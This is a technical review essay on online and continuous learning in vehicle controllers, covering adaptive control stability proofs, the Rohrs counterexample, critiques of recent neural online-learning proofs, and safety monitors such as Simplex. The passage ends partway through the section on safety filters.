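# Online and continuous learning in safety-critical vehicle controllers: where learning is confined and where it spreads

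## What a vehicle controller is and where learning can enter it

A vehicle controller is the computer system that turns measurements of a vehicle and its surroundings into commands for the steering, motor and brakes, or, on an aircraft, for the control surfaces and engines. It is safety-critical because a wrong command can injure or kill someone. Many controllers now contain learned models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on parameters that a training procedure has fitted to data. A model can have anywhere from one parameter to several billion. Normally the model is frozen, meaning that its parameters stay fixed between approved software releases. In online learning, the vehicle itself changes a model's parameters using data that arrive while it operates. Continuous learning is any repeated learning after release, including when a manufacturer retrains a model elsewhere and sends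 it to vehicles by radio as an over-the-air update.

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the controller and the vehicle as a pair of equations, which in slightly simplified form are:

u_k = π(x_k, r_k)

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)

At time step k, the controller π takes the state x, such as position, speed and heading, and a reference r, such as the path to follow, and returns a command u. The vehicle's physics, f, turn that command and any disturbance w, such as wind, into the next state, which goes back into the controller to form a closed loop. The output of a model inside this loop affects its next input, so a small, steady error can take the vehicle into situations absent from the training data. In an open-loop test, the inputs come from recorded data and do not depend on the model's output.

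### From sensors to actuators

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a sequence of modules. It starts with the sensors, which are cameras, radar, LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distance), satellite positioning, and inertial units that measure acceleration and rotation. Localization places the vehicle on a map. Perception turns the sensor data into objects, free space and road layout. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds, and planning chooses a path and a speed. Tracking control then compares the vehicle's motion with the plan and computes the steering, throttle and brake commands that the actuators carry out.

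The stages run at different rates. For a fully autonomous car, *Enabling Level-4 Autonomous Driving on a Single $1k Off-the-Shelf Card* (Sung, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives 30 camera images, 10 LiDAR scans and 100 position updates a second. Object tracking, prediction and planning each run ten times a second, and a command goes out to the actuators every 10 milliseconds. For radar, *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) gives 10 to 30 measurements a second. The data shrink from about 100 megabytes of raw measurements a second to 5 megabytes of objects and then 200 kilobytes of tracks and forecasts. The planner receives roughly 0.2% of the original data and cannot recover a pedestrian whom perception has missed. The review *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) gives the standard example of a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path and possibly a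 collision.

The last stage must issue its command every 10 milliseconds, even if nothing new has arrived from upstream. If perception is late, the command rests on old information, which Sung and colleagues compare to driving blindly. How much this matters depends on whether the command is updated between perception results. In the closed-loop tests of *Beyond Planning* (2026), a driving network that held each command until the next perception result failed badly once perception slowed to five results a second. The same network drove about as well as before when a fast inner path kept updating the command between results.

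A module can deliver ten results a second even when each is half a second old, so its delay has to be measured separately from its rate. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, timed a full-size vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving program. It took an average of 522 milliseconds to get from sensor data to a driving decision, before any actuator moved: 91 for preprocessing, 31 for localization, 281 for perception and 119 for planning. Passing messages between programs accounted for 369 of the 522 milliseconds. At 40 miles an hour, the car travels more than 9 metres in the average delay. In the slowest 1% of cases, the delay exceeded a second.

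That is one vehicle and one software setup, and other measurements differ widely. *Beyond Planning* puts perception at about 16 milliseconds in a 50-millisecond cycle. *ADPerf* (2025) reports 128 milliseconds for Autoware's detection pipeline in a simulator, and that Apollo, another open-source program, dropped 52.7% of its LiDAR frames when they arrived at 20 a second. Learning on the vehicle takes computing time, and if an adapting network produces the same outputs later than before, the closed loop has changed.

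An end-to-end network joins these stages. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the term to any system that developers optimise as a whole for a final driving action or motion plan. They deliberately include networks that keep intermediate structure, such as maps of occupied space or lists of objects. The system is end-to-end because training carries corrections for errors in the driving output back through every stage to the raw sensor input. Nebot and Berrio Perez cite version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, as an example of a single network replacing the whole stack from camera input to actuation.

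In a modular vehicle, an engineer can retrain the detector without changing the planner's parameters, then test the detector against a list of known objects. An update to a jointly trained network can change parameters throughout the network, and there may be no clear interface for testing the changed part separately. The difference is one of degree, because many end-to-end networks still have readable intermediate outputs, and changing the detector in a modular vehicle still affects what the planner does.

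### What learning may change, and when

Almost every case of learning in a vehicle controller can be classified by how much of the vehicle's behaviour the learning may change and when the change takes effect. The narrowest scope is a calibration number, which describes the vehicle or how a sensor is mounted on it. Next comes perception, then a local decision, which is one bounded choice or estimate, such as following gap or tyre grip, that the vehicle makes while the planner and its goals stay fixed. The broadest is the driving policy, which maps what the vehicle senses to the path or commands it chooses. The table gives illustrative examples.

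| | During a drive | Between drives | At a fleet release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration number | A car estimates its steering-angle offset on a straight road | A car stores the rolling radius of its worn tyres for the next trip | The maker sends out a better default tyre stiffness for one car model |
| Perception | A camera network shifts its internal statistics as fog comes down | A delivery robot retrains its pavement detector overnight on the day's images | All cars receive a detector that the maker has retrained on images of electric scooters |
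| Local decision | A truck lowers its grip estimate after a wheel slips, and leaves a longer gap | A car adopts the following gap that its owner kept last week | All cars receive a new estimate of how small a gap to accept at a roundabout |
| Driving policy | A ground robot alters its steering network after each correction by its operator | A test car retrains its planner overnight on the day's takeovers | All cars receive a retrained end-to-end network |

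The top left corner is ordinary engineering. For example, openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, continuously estimates the steering ratio, tyre stiffness and steering offset of the car it runs on. The methods in the bottom row are newer. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a driving policy that monitors its own competence, requests an expert's help when it predicts trouble, and updates itself from the expert's interventions. The experiments included a physical unmanned ground vehicle. The fleet cycle that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe belongs in the bottom right corner. In that cycle, software selects relevant data from customers' cars, the developer retrains the model on the data, and the new version goes back to the fleet.

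The columns further to the right in the table leave more time for testing. A vehicle that learns during a drive uses the new parameters at once, and no engineer has examined them. Learning overnight leaves time for at least an automatic check. Before a fleet release, the manufacturer can run every test it owns, but a mistake that gets through reaches all the vehicles, whereas a mistake that one vehicle learns by itself stays in that vehicle. Learning during a drive also means that cars with identical software may differ slightly within days.

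### Confined in parameters, confined in effect

Learning is confined in parameters if it can alter only a named set of numbers or one module. It is confined in effect if its influence on the vehicle's motion stays within a stated bound. Confinement in parameters gives little assurance of confinement in effect, as a braking example shows, though it is often presented as reassurance in descriptions of learning systems.

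A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and braking at 6 m/s² needs v²/2a = 400/12, or about 33 metres, to stop. Suppose that only its obstacle detector learns, and that after adapting to new conditions it reports an obstacle half a second later than before. The car then travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres further before the brakes come on. If the obstacle was 33 metres away when the old detector would have reported it, the car now hits it at about 11 metres per second (39 km/h), even though no control parameter has changed and the planner and brake controller work exactly as they did in testing.

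Slower computation could cause such a delay, and so could missed frames. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) treats a detector's recall, the share of real objects that it finds, as the chance of a detection in any one frame. If frames are independent, the average wait is one frame divided by the recall. At ten frames a second, a very large fall in recall, from 0.9 to 0.17, lengthens the average wait from 1.1 frames to 5.9, an increase close to the half second in the example. But independence is an optimistic assumption, because successive images are nearly alike and a detector that misses an obstacle once will probably miss it again. A much smaller drop in average recall can therefore hide a long delay for one particular obstacle.

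Even if learning changes only one parameter, such as a grip estimate, an error can be dangerous. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan et al., 2026) calculates stopping distance as reaction distance plus braking distance. For a car travelling at 30 miles an hour with a one-second reaction time, the total is 25.8 metres on dry asphalt (friction coefficient 0.75) and 50.7 metres on wet asphalt (0.25). A controller whose learned grip estimate stays at the dry value on the wet road therefore starts braking about 25 metres too late.

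Limits on learned parameters help, but what they permit on the road depends on the steering geometry and the speed. Openpilot's published learner, *Source code for selfdrive.locationd.paramsd*, keeps its estimate of road roll between −10 and 10 degrees and caps the change in steering-angle offset at 20 degrees a second. If a car has a steering ratio of 15 to 1 and a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, an error of one degree at the steering wheel moves it about a third of a metre sideways in two seconds at 20 m/s, and more than three quarters of a metre at 30 m/s. These distances assume that lane-keeping feedback has not yet corrected anything.

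*ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measured illustration. It updated learned planners on successive groups of driving scenarios, then tested them in a simulator built from real driving logs. One planner was updated through adapters, small layers added to an otherwise fixed network, which made up 0.61% of its parameters. In the main run, its closed-loop driving score fell from 0.823 to 0.318, and it failed 28 of the 48 scenarios it had passed before the updates. Retraining all the parameters on the same sequence did less harm, leaving a score of 0.538.

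The result depended heavily on the order of the training groups. With the order reversed, the adapter version kept a score of 0.776. With the original order and stored examples from earlier groups mixed in, it kept 0.828, which is no measurable change. Training the same 0.61% of parameters could ruin the planner or leave it intact, so the share of parameters trained did not predict the outcome. These were offline updates, and each score came from 56 twenty-second scenarios, so the exact figures are less reliable than the spread.

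Learning can also be confined in its effect without being confined in its parameters. A neural network of any size can rewrite itself freely while its output is clipped so that it adds or removes at most 0.5 m/s² of braking. In the worst case, the car at 20 m/s brakes at 5.5 instead of 6 m/s² and stops in 36.4 metres, 3 metres farther than planned. That limit holds whatever the network has learned, provided that the clipping and the rest of the chain work correctly.

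### Why change a tested model at all

The case for learning after release is that driving conditions change. Tyres wear, loads shift, rain cuts grip by half or more, and new kinds of road user appear. Vassilev and colleagues, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested five pretrained object detectors on stop signs in simulated and real scenes. Fog and low sun impaired detection most, and distance made it worse in all conditions. These were general-purpose research models, so the size of the loss may differ in a production car. Their wider point still applies: the only known remedy for unfamiliar conditions is training on data that represent them, and nobody can collect data for every condition in advance.

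Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Online Active Learning Architecture for Safety-Critical Control Systems*, arguing that the mismatch is structural because a frozen model has to interpret every new situation through what it learned before deployment. More data alone, they argue, will not fix this. They cite the accident of a Cruise robotaxi in October 2023 and repeated collisions with stationary emergency vehicles. They propose a network that keeps correcting itself using the difference between its predictions and later sensor measurements. The paper describes the architecture but leaves tests on actual tasks to later work, so it supports the claim about frozen models better than it supports the proposed solution.

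Online learning looks strongest for slow or persistent changes, such as wear, load or an hour of rain, and weakest for the rare events that arguments for it usually start with. A car brakes thousands of times while its tyres wear down, and a learning rule can use every one of those stops. But the car may meet a fire engine parked across its lane only once, and the error it could learn from comes with the collision. For such rare events, retraining on the experience of a whole fleet seems more natural.

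The objection to updating a model in service is that every test result, proof and kilometre of safe driving applies to a particular set of parameters. Once these change, the evidence describes a model that is no longer in the vehicle. Li and colleagues give reason to doubt that a small update to a good model will probably leave it good. Across their 24 main runs, with two planners and several updating methods, no update measurably improved closed-loop driving over the model already in service. Training on all the scenario groups together recovered much of the loss but produced no gain. A manufacturer with far more data and a slower release process may well do better, and Nebot and Berrio Perez describe how developers can compare a candidate with recorded fleet driving before they release it. That comparison takes time and requires a fixed candidate, so it cannot be used to check each change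 in a model that learns during a drive.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical proof covers every situation that satisfies its assumptions, which testing cannot do. Proofs suit adaptive control, in which a fixed rule uses an error signal to adjust parameters during operation, but Shen and colleagues note that strict proofs can normally handle only a limited number of variables. Schoellig and colleagues, who focus on learning that ends before operation begins, list robust stability among the guarantees available for learned linear models. They list the guarantees as "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error.

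Simulation can stage any number of crashes at no risk, but open-loop and closed-loop tests can give opposite results. In open loop, the updated version of the second planner that Li and colleagues studied came closer than the original to the human driver's path in 6 of 12 runs. In closed loop, it scored below the original in all 12. Experiments on adapting perception have a similar gap, since they often count correct detections on recorded images, and researchers can work out the effect on stopping distance only by running the rest of the chain.

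Flight and track tests include real tyres, wind and actuator delay, but only for a limited number of hours and in conditions that the experimenters chose. If the vehicle also carries a safety monitor, a separate subsystem that can brake on its own, the test measures the two together and provides little evidence about the learning component alone. Records from vehicles in service cover the conditions those vehicles met on the road. But a fleet that received four model updates in a year drove with five different models, and serious crashes are rare enough that no single version may have driven far enough for its safety to be judged. Laws and standards determine which model updates a manufacturer may make without asking for approval again, but they do not measure safety.

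## Proofs of stability for controllers that adapt while running

A controller with fixed parameters is stable if the vehicle returns to its intended motion after a small push. An adaptive controller's parameters also change, so a stability proof has to cover the vehicle and the parameters together. Control engineers had such proofs by the end of the 1970s. The simplest takes a few lines, and it fails in ways that recur in large neural networks.

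### The simplest adaptive controller

Let x be how far a vehicle has strayed from where it should be, for example its sideways distance from the middle of the lane. Suppose that

x' = ax + u

where x' is the rate at which x changes, u is the controller's command and a is a constant that nobody knows. If a is positive, the deviation grows by itself. The controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation, with a strength k called the gain, and raises the gain for as long as any deviation remains:

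u = −kx

k' = γx²

The positive number γ sets how fast the controller learns. Together the equations give x' = (a − k)x, so the deviation starts to shrink once k exceeds a.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that works like stored energy: it is never negative, and if it never rises, the system cannot run away. Pick any ideal gain k* = a + m, which exceeds a by a margin m > 0, and define

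V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ)

Its rate of change is

V' = xx' + (k − k*)k'/γ = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = −mx²

The update rule k' = γx² is chosen so that the current gain k cancels. Since V never rises, x and k stay bounded. V also cannot fall below zero, so the integral of mx² over all time is finite and x must decay to zero. The controller needs neither a nor k*, because k* appears only in the proof.

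The equations also have an exact solution, in which (k − a)² + γx² stays constant. With a = 1 per second, γ = 1, and starting values of k = 0 and x = 0.1, the deviation grows to 1.005 over about three seconds and then returns to zero, while k settles at 2.005. If x is in metres, the car strays about a metre from the middle of its lane before the controller has learned enough to bring it back. The proof holds throughout, because a stability proof of this kind rules out the deviation growing without bound but puts no useful limit on the initial deviation.

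The proof assumes that:

- the command acts at once, with no delay and no lag in the actuator;
- the command pushes in the direction that the designer expects;
- a stays constant;
- the sensor reports x exactly;
- nothing else pushes on the vehicle;
- the actuator can deliver whatever −kx demands.

The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) calls similar conditions for larger systems the "ideal case". The designer must know the delay, an upper limit on the system's complexity, and the sign of the command's effect. If the sign is wrong in the example above, the controller pushes the car the wrong way, pushes harder as the deviation grows, and sends x to infinity in about three seconds.

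### A constant push and a tenth of a second

Now let a steady crosswind or a sloping road add a constant disturbance d, so that x' = (a − k)x + d. Once k is well above a, the deviation settles near d/(k − a). This is small but never zero, so k keeps rising at the rate γd²/(k − a)². Integrating gives

(k − a)³ ≈ 3γd²t

The gain therefore grows without bound, roughly as the cube root of 3γd²t. In a system with no delay, this growth would be harmless because a higher gain only holds x closer to zero.

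Real loops have delay. If each command uses a measurement that is 0.1 seconds old, the loop can sustain an oscillation of frequency ω when k cos(0.1ω) = a and k sin(0.1ω) = ω. For a = 1, the solution is ω = 15.04 radians per second and k = 15.08. Above that gain, corrections arrive so late that they make the oscillation grow.

With γ = d = 1, the gain reaches this limit after 14.08³/3 = 930 seconds (15.5 minutes). The gain k is 6.6 after one minute, 10.7 after five and 14.9 after fifteen, while the deviation falls from 0.18 to 0.10 to 0.07. An engineer who watches only the deviation sees the controller improving right up to the failure. Then an oscillation with a period of about 0.4 seconds begins to grow. This growth makes the gain rise faster, and the gain cannot come back down because k' = γx² is never negative.

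The time to failure depends on the square of the disturbance's strength. At a tenth of the strength, the same loop runs for almost 26 hours before it fails, so it would pass an afternoon's track test.

### Caps, dead zones and leakage

Engineers have three standard ways to stop the drift. A cap, or projection, keeps the gain k from rising past a fixed value. A dead zone switches learning off while the deviation is below a threshold. Leakage adds a term that pulls k back towards zero, giving k' = γx² − σk. The table gives their effects in the example above, with the same delay and disturbance.

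| Change to the learning rule | Where k settles | Remaining deviation | Constant disturbance that makes the loop unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nowhere | Shrinks until the loop fails | Any, given time |
| Cap at k = 10 | 10 | 0.11 | None |
| Dead zone of 0.2 | 6 | 0.20 | Above about 2.8 |
| Leakage with σ = 0.01 | 5.3 | 0.23 | Above about 5.5 |

The cap looks best here, and the original proof still holds as long as some ideal gain k* lies below it. But the designer has to know in advance that a will stay below 10 and that a gain of 10 is safe with the delay in the loop, and adaptation was supposed to find out much of this. At k = 10, the capped loop also goes unstable if the delay rises from 0.1 to 0.148 seconds, which a slower perception module could cause without changing k. The cap therefore limits the learned gain, but it limits the gain's effect on the loop only for delays that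 the designer allowed for.

A dead zone requires a good estimate of the largest disturbance. With d = 3 instead of 1, the deviation stays outside the dead zone until k reaches 16, and the loop fails in under two minutes. The controller also allows a permanent deviation of up to 0.2 inside the dead zone.

Leakage makes the controller lose the gain it has learned. If the crosswind stops, x falls towards zero and k decays until it is less than a. The deviation then grows until the controller has relearned the gain, so the vehicle can run quietly for minutes and then swing out. It eventually settles at k = a with a deviation of √(σa/γ) = 0.1, even with no disturbance, whereas the unmodified rule would have brought the deviation to zero. This trade-off is awkward for a vehicle because the leakage causes these deviations in calm conditions.

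### The counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues

The adaptive controllers in the research literature around 1980 had the same weakness as the toy example above. The standard demonstration is *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985). Unmodelled dynamics are the parts of a real system's response that the designer's equations leave out, such as the bending of a wing or the lag of a hydraulic valve. They always exist at high frequencies.

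Their simulated system was nominally first order, with the transfer function 2/(s + 1). They added a heavily damped second-order response, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which was about fifteen times as fast and which the adaptive controller did not account for. The controller adjusted two gains to make the output follow a reference model. Both gains started at values for which the linearised equations were stable.

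| Reference signal | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable in under 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability observed |
| Constant 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable in under 75 seconds |
| Constant 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle, then unstable in under 10 minutes |
| Zero | Constant 3.0 | Output settles with an error, then unstable in under 19 minutes |

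At 16.1 radians per second, the neglected dynamics delay the response by half a cycle, so corrections reinforce the error. A designer can keep such frequencies out of the reference signal. The last two rows are more worrying because a disturbance of any frequency, including a constant one, was enough.

Rohrs and colleagues traced the failure to the learning rule, which multiplies the error by another signal from the loop and adds up the product over time. If both signals contain the same frequency, their product has a constant part, and the sum grows for as long as the disturbance lasts. The x² term in the simple controller has the same effect. Rohrs and colleagues also found that the time to instability varies inversely with the square of the disturbance that remains at the output, as in the cube-root formula, and that filtering the signals does not solve the problem. Rohrs's doctoral thesis,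 *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, covered a wider range of methods, including self-tuning and dead-beat controllers.

Researchers disagreed about how much followed from this. An earlier version, which Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) issued as an MIT report under the same title, concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be considered as serious practical alternatives to other methods of control". The milder journal version allowed such algorithms where a known stable backup controller or some other "safety net" can take over, which is roughly the role of today's safety filters and monitors. In a commentary in the journal, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström pointed out that several practical adaptive systems already checked the quality of their data and switched adaptation off when it was poor. He summed up the rule as "don't fit a model to bad data".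 There had been an earlier warning in 1967, when an X-15 rocket plane with an adaptive controller broke up in the air.

Both sides seem to have been right about different things. The simulations showed that the published proofs did not apply to physical machines, since every physical machine violates the proofs' assumptions, but they did not show that adaptation with added safeguards must fail.

### What robust adaptive control added

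Researchers responded with modified learning rules, including the three described above, and called the result robust adaptive control. Useful guarantees took much longer. In a timeline of the field, the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) lists guaranteed robustness margins as a separate, later milestone. The thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* says that obtaining margins that were quantifiable and meaningful in practice remained an open problem after the early 1980s.

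Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, proved that capping the adapted parameters, a method called projection, keeps every signal bounded in systems with one state. The result holds for any reference input and starting point, and for a class of neglected dynamics that includes the one in the Rohrs simulations. They note that most earlier results were qualitative, held only near an operating point, or depended on a suitably varied reference signal. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, gave a related result for linear systems in which the controller can measure every state. When a parameter is at its cap it is constant, so the loop behaves like an ordinary linear system, whose margins engineers know how to calculate.

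For controllers that work in discrete steps, as all digital ones do, *Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) proves a bound in which the effect of each past disturbance fades by a factor λ₁ at every step, after an initial amplification of at most c₁. These effects add up to a total amplification of at most c₁/(1 − λ₁). If c₁ = 2 and λ₁ = 0.9, for example, the total is 20, and the loop tolerates neglected dynamics that feed back less than a twentieth of the state. Because the guarantee covers only fairly small neglected dynamics, a designer would need good measurements of the vehicle to know that it applies.

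Stability is harder to prove for nonlinear systems. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning*, a 2019 comparison of the two fields, notes that the models behind adaptive controllers are linearised approximations that may hold only around an operating point, and that guarantees are not global once they allow for neglected dynamics and limits on state and command. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for a broad class of nonlinear systems, provided that the neglected part stays below a threshold δ₀. If the model is a neural network, its approximation error counts towards the neglected part. A deeper or wider network may reduce that error, but it can also react more sharply to small changes in its input, which lowers δ₀ and weakens the guarantee. Schoellig and colleagues list limiting how strongly a network amplifies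 changes in its input as one route to stability for learned neural models, though mainly for models that finish learning before the vehicle moves.

### Why a small error does not show that the parameters are right

In the first example, k settled at 2.005 when the true a was 1. If x had started at 1 instead of 0.1, k would have settled at 2.41. The deviation goes to zero in both cases, which shows only that k was large enough.

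The problem is worse with two parameters, because their errors can cancel. Suppose a cruise controller learns the force resisting a car as c₀ + c₁v², where v is the speed, and the true values are 200 newtons and 0.5. At a steady 20 metres per second the force is 200 + 0.5 × 400 = 400 newtons. A controller that has learned c₀ = 0 and c₁ = 1 also predicts 400 newtons, so it can drive at that speed for hours without an error that would correct its parameters. At 35 metres per second the true force is about 812 newtons and the prediction is 1,225, roughly 50% too high.

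The remedy is persistent excitation, which means that the inputs vary enough, within every stretch of some fixed length T, to test every combination of parameters. Formally, if φ is the vector of signals that multiply the parameters, here (1, v²), there must be a constant α > 0 such that

∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ αI

over every window from t to t + T, where I is the identity matrix. At constant speed φ never changes direction, and the condition fails. Driving at two clearly different speeds within each window satisfies it.

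Excitation also helps against the drift that Rohrs and colleagues found, because it makes the ideal adaptive loop settle exponentially fast, and such a loop can absorb some disturbance. But they warned that the tolerated amount may be extremely small. The excitation also has to be at low frequencies, since high ones excite the neglected dynamics, and strong enough to outweigh the disturbance. A long straight motorway provides little excitation, and a car that weaved or varied its speed to create more would alarm its passengers. Åström's alternative, to monitor the excitation and stop learning when it is too weak, seems more suitable for vehicles, although the controller would then not adapt for much of the journey.

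### Online Active Learning

Online Active Learning, by Shen and colleagues, is the most ambitious recent attempt to extend this theory to deep networks. The paper on its architecture contains the argument against frozen models described earlier. The proof is in a companion paper by a partly different team, *End-to-End Stability of Online Active Learning in Large-Scale Neural Systems* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

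The network's prediction model compresses the sensor data into a short internal description, called the latent representation, which might encode lane geometry, obstacles and motion. A reconstruction model turns this description back into a sensor signal. With each new measurement, the network uses the difference between the reconstructed and the measured signal to correct the parameters of both models, so it needs no human labels.

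A network that reconstructs its own input can learn to copy it without representing anything useful. To avoid this, the architecture paper proposes that the network either predict one sensor's signal from another's or reconstruct the current image from the previous one and an estimate of the motion between them.

In the basic version, one error at the output corrects every layer. On its way back through a deep network, that error can fade to nothing or grow out of proportion. So the practical versions give each layer i an error of its own, the difference between its forward output y⁽ⁱ⁾ and a reconstruction of that output, ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾:

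ε⁽ⁱ⁾ = ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾ − y⁽ⁱ⁾

The learning rules also contain a damping term, −κθ, which pulls the parameters θ towards zero. This term is the same as the leakage in the simple controller.

Shen and colleagues argue that a layered network with a live error signal combines the capacity of deep learning with the self-correction of adaptive control. They add that a large reconstruction error can reveal unfamiliar conditions. This is sensible, but it supports measuring the error more than learning from it, because a frozen network could also detect a large error and the vehicle could slow down in response.

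Reconstructing a scene accurately also doesn't ensure driving safely through it. A pedestrian who fills 40 by 100 pixels of a 1920 by 1080 image takes up about 0.2% of it. If every pixel counts equally, a network can reconstruct the image very well while representing the pedestrian badly. To show that better reconstruction would help in the cases Shen and colleagues cite, such as collisions with stationary emergency vehicles, one would need evidence that it leads to earlier braking. Like the architecture paper, the stability paper reports no experiments.

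#### The energy argument

The architecture paper argues for stability with the energy e²/2, where e is the reconstruction error. For a single output, the error obeys

e' = v − ge

g is the speed of correction, and v is the rate at which changes in the scene and the sensor signal create new error. Shen and colleagues drop v because they treat it as negligible compared with the learning, so the energy always falls. If v is kept, the error settles at v/g instead of zero, and the energy rises whenever the error is below v/g.

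Dropping v is reasonable for slow changes, such as dusk, but it is a poor approximation when a pedestrian steps out or the car turns sharply, which is when accurate perception matters most. Raising g shrinks the remaining error, but delay limits g just as it limited k. If corrections arrive 0.1 seconds late, this loop becomes unstable above g = π/0.2, or about 15.7 per second.

#### The conditions of the stability proof

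The stability paper is more careful, and its analysis starts from the right problem. Shen and colleagues show that a falling output error does not make the parameters converge, because many different sets of parameters give a multilayer network the same output. Once the error is zero, learning stops wherever the parameters happen to be. Their final theorem claims stability under three conditions:

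- every activation function, the nonlinear step in each layer, is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing;
- the sensitivity of the output to each layer's parameters never vanishes and never changes sign anywhere in the operating range;
- the inputs are persistently exciting.

The popular ReLU activation, which outputs zero for every negative input, fails the first condition, but a designer can replace it. The condition on sensitivity is much harder to meet. The paper acknowledges that suitable activations are not enough, since the condition also depends on the weights. In an ordinary network, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, does not change the output for any input. There are therefore always several equally good sets of parameters, which cannot be distinguished by any amount of excitation. The theorem's unique target can exist only if the operating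 range excludes all but one of these copies, and the paper does not explain how to ensure that.

The excitation condition is also hard to meet. According to the paper, the inputs to a node at any instant test only one combination of its weights. A node with 1,000 inputs therefore needs at least 1,000 independent input patterns. At 30 images a second that takes at least 33 seconds, even if no two images resemble each other, and a car at 20 metres per second travels almost 670 metres in that time. The right parameters must hardly change over that distance. The paper's excitation condition for the whole network also has its matrices in an order that tests the outputs instead of the parameters, but the theorem relies on the single-node version, which has the correct form.

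The damping term causes a more serious problem. Shen and colleagues write the learning rule for a layer as θ' = −κθ + λJe, where J is the sensitivity and λ the learning rate. Let δ = θ* − θ be the distance from the ideal parameters θ*. For a constant θ*, the rule gives

δ' = −κδ + κθ* − λJe

The proof's equations omit the middle term κθ*, so in them δ shrinks to zero. When the term is included, the parameters settle somewhere between zero and their ideal values. For a single parameter with e = Jδ, it settles at θ*λJ²/(κ + λJ²). If κ is 0.1 and λJ² is 0.9, the parameter settles at 90% of its ideal value. If the parameter's error has no effect on e during the current driving, J is zero and damping shrinks the parameter to zero.

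According to the paper, a larger κ makes the parameter error decay faster. With the missing term restored, a larger κ makes the parameters approach a worse answer faster. The flaw looks repairable. Damping towards the pretrained values instead of zero would at least preserve what the network had learned before release, and it might well still be possible to prove that the error stays bounded, though not that it reaches zero. As printed, however, the convergence proof does not hold for the paper's learning rule.

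A smaller disagreement is about a shortcut that uses only the signs of the sensitivities, not their sizes. The stability paper treats this as safe in general, but the architecture paper says coupled outputs need extra conditions. The architecture paper is right. Suppose one parameter affects two outputs with sensitivities of 3 and 1, and the errors are 1 and −2. The full rule computes 3 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 1 and raises the parameter. The shortcut computes 1 − 2 = −1 and lowers the parameter, which increases the total error.

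Even a complete proof would concern only the network's parameters and reconstruction error, and would not include the equation for the vehicle's motion. It would treat sensor data as an external input and the latent representation as an output for "planning or control". On the road, that representation changes the steering, the steering changes what the camera sees, and the new images drive the next correction. The simple controller failed in this outer loop.

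### A local correction with a wider effect

Shen and colleagues stress that when each layer has its own error, no layer's parameters act directly on another's during learning, and they describe this as insulating the system against destabilisation. This confines the parameter updates, but every later layer, and the planner after them, still uses the output of the layer that has changed.

A network with one weight in each direction shows how this can go wrong. The prediction model turns a sensor value s into an internal value z = ws, and the reconstruction model computes ŝ = qz. The reconstruction error is zero whenever qw = 1. If learning drifts from w = 1, q = 1 to w = 1.1, q ≈ 0.909, the error stays at zero while z grows by 10%.

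Suppose a planner with frozen parameters uses z as the distance to an obstacle. The car in the earlier braking example needs 33.3 metres to stop, so its planner brakes when z reaches 33.3 metres. But the true distance is then 30.3 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 6 metres per second (22 km/h). The learning error is zero throughout, and the planner behaves exactly as it did in testing.

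The architecture paper suggests that the backward weights should mirror the forward ones in some of its variants. In this example, that would force q = w and prevent the drift in scale. With several internal values, however, a linear layer could still rotate them into one another without any reconstruction error, so the number the planner reads as distance would partly encode speed. Retraining the planner along with the network would keep the two consistent, but the driving policy would then be learning too.

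Some adaptive controllers avoid the problem by keeping the representation fixed. Neural-Fly, a drone controller, freezes the network that computes its features and adapts only the coefficients that combine them into a correction force. A perception network that has to adapt its internal layers would need a limit on what the planner reads from it. For example, the limit could cap the difference between the distance it reports and the distance reported by a frozen copy running alongside it. Neither Online Active Learning paper proposes such a limit.

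## Safety filters and monitors around a controller that learns

By 1985, Rohrs and colleagues accepted adaptive controllers in machines with a "safety net" that could take over. Engineers now propose a similar arrangement for neural networks, in which learning can change the controller's parameters freely, but a fixed layer between the controller and the actuators limits the effect on the vehicle. The layer can be a safety monitor, which brakes in an emergency, or a safety filter, which changes a proposed command that would take the vehicle out of a set of states judged safe.

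### An untrusted controller with a trusted backup

The best-known design is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. Chow, Richmond and colleagues explain it in *Certified Control* as a design in which an untrusted controller runs in parallel with a simple, carefully developed backup. The untrusted controller performs well but may contain neural networks that nobody can verify. The designer defines a safe region, which excludes collisions, and inside it a smaller recovery region, from which the backup can always bring the vehicle under control without leaving the safe region. The untrusted controller drives within the recovery region, and the backup takes over at its boundary. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a complex main controller and a secondary one that uses the control laws of the older 747.

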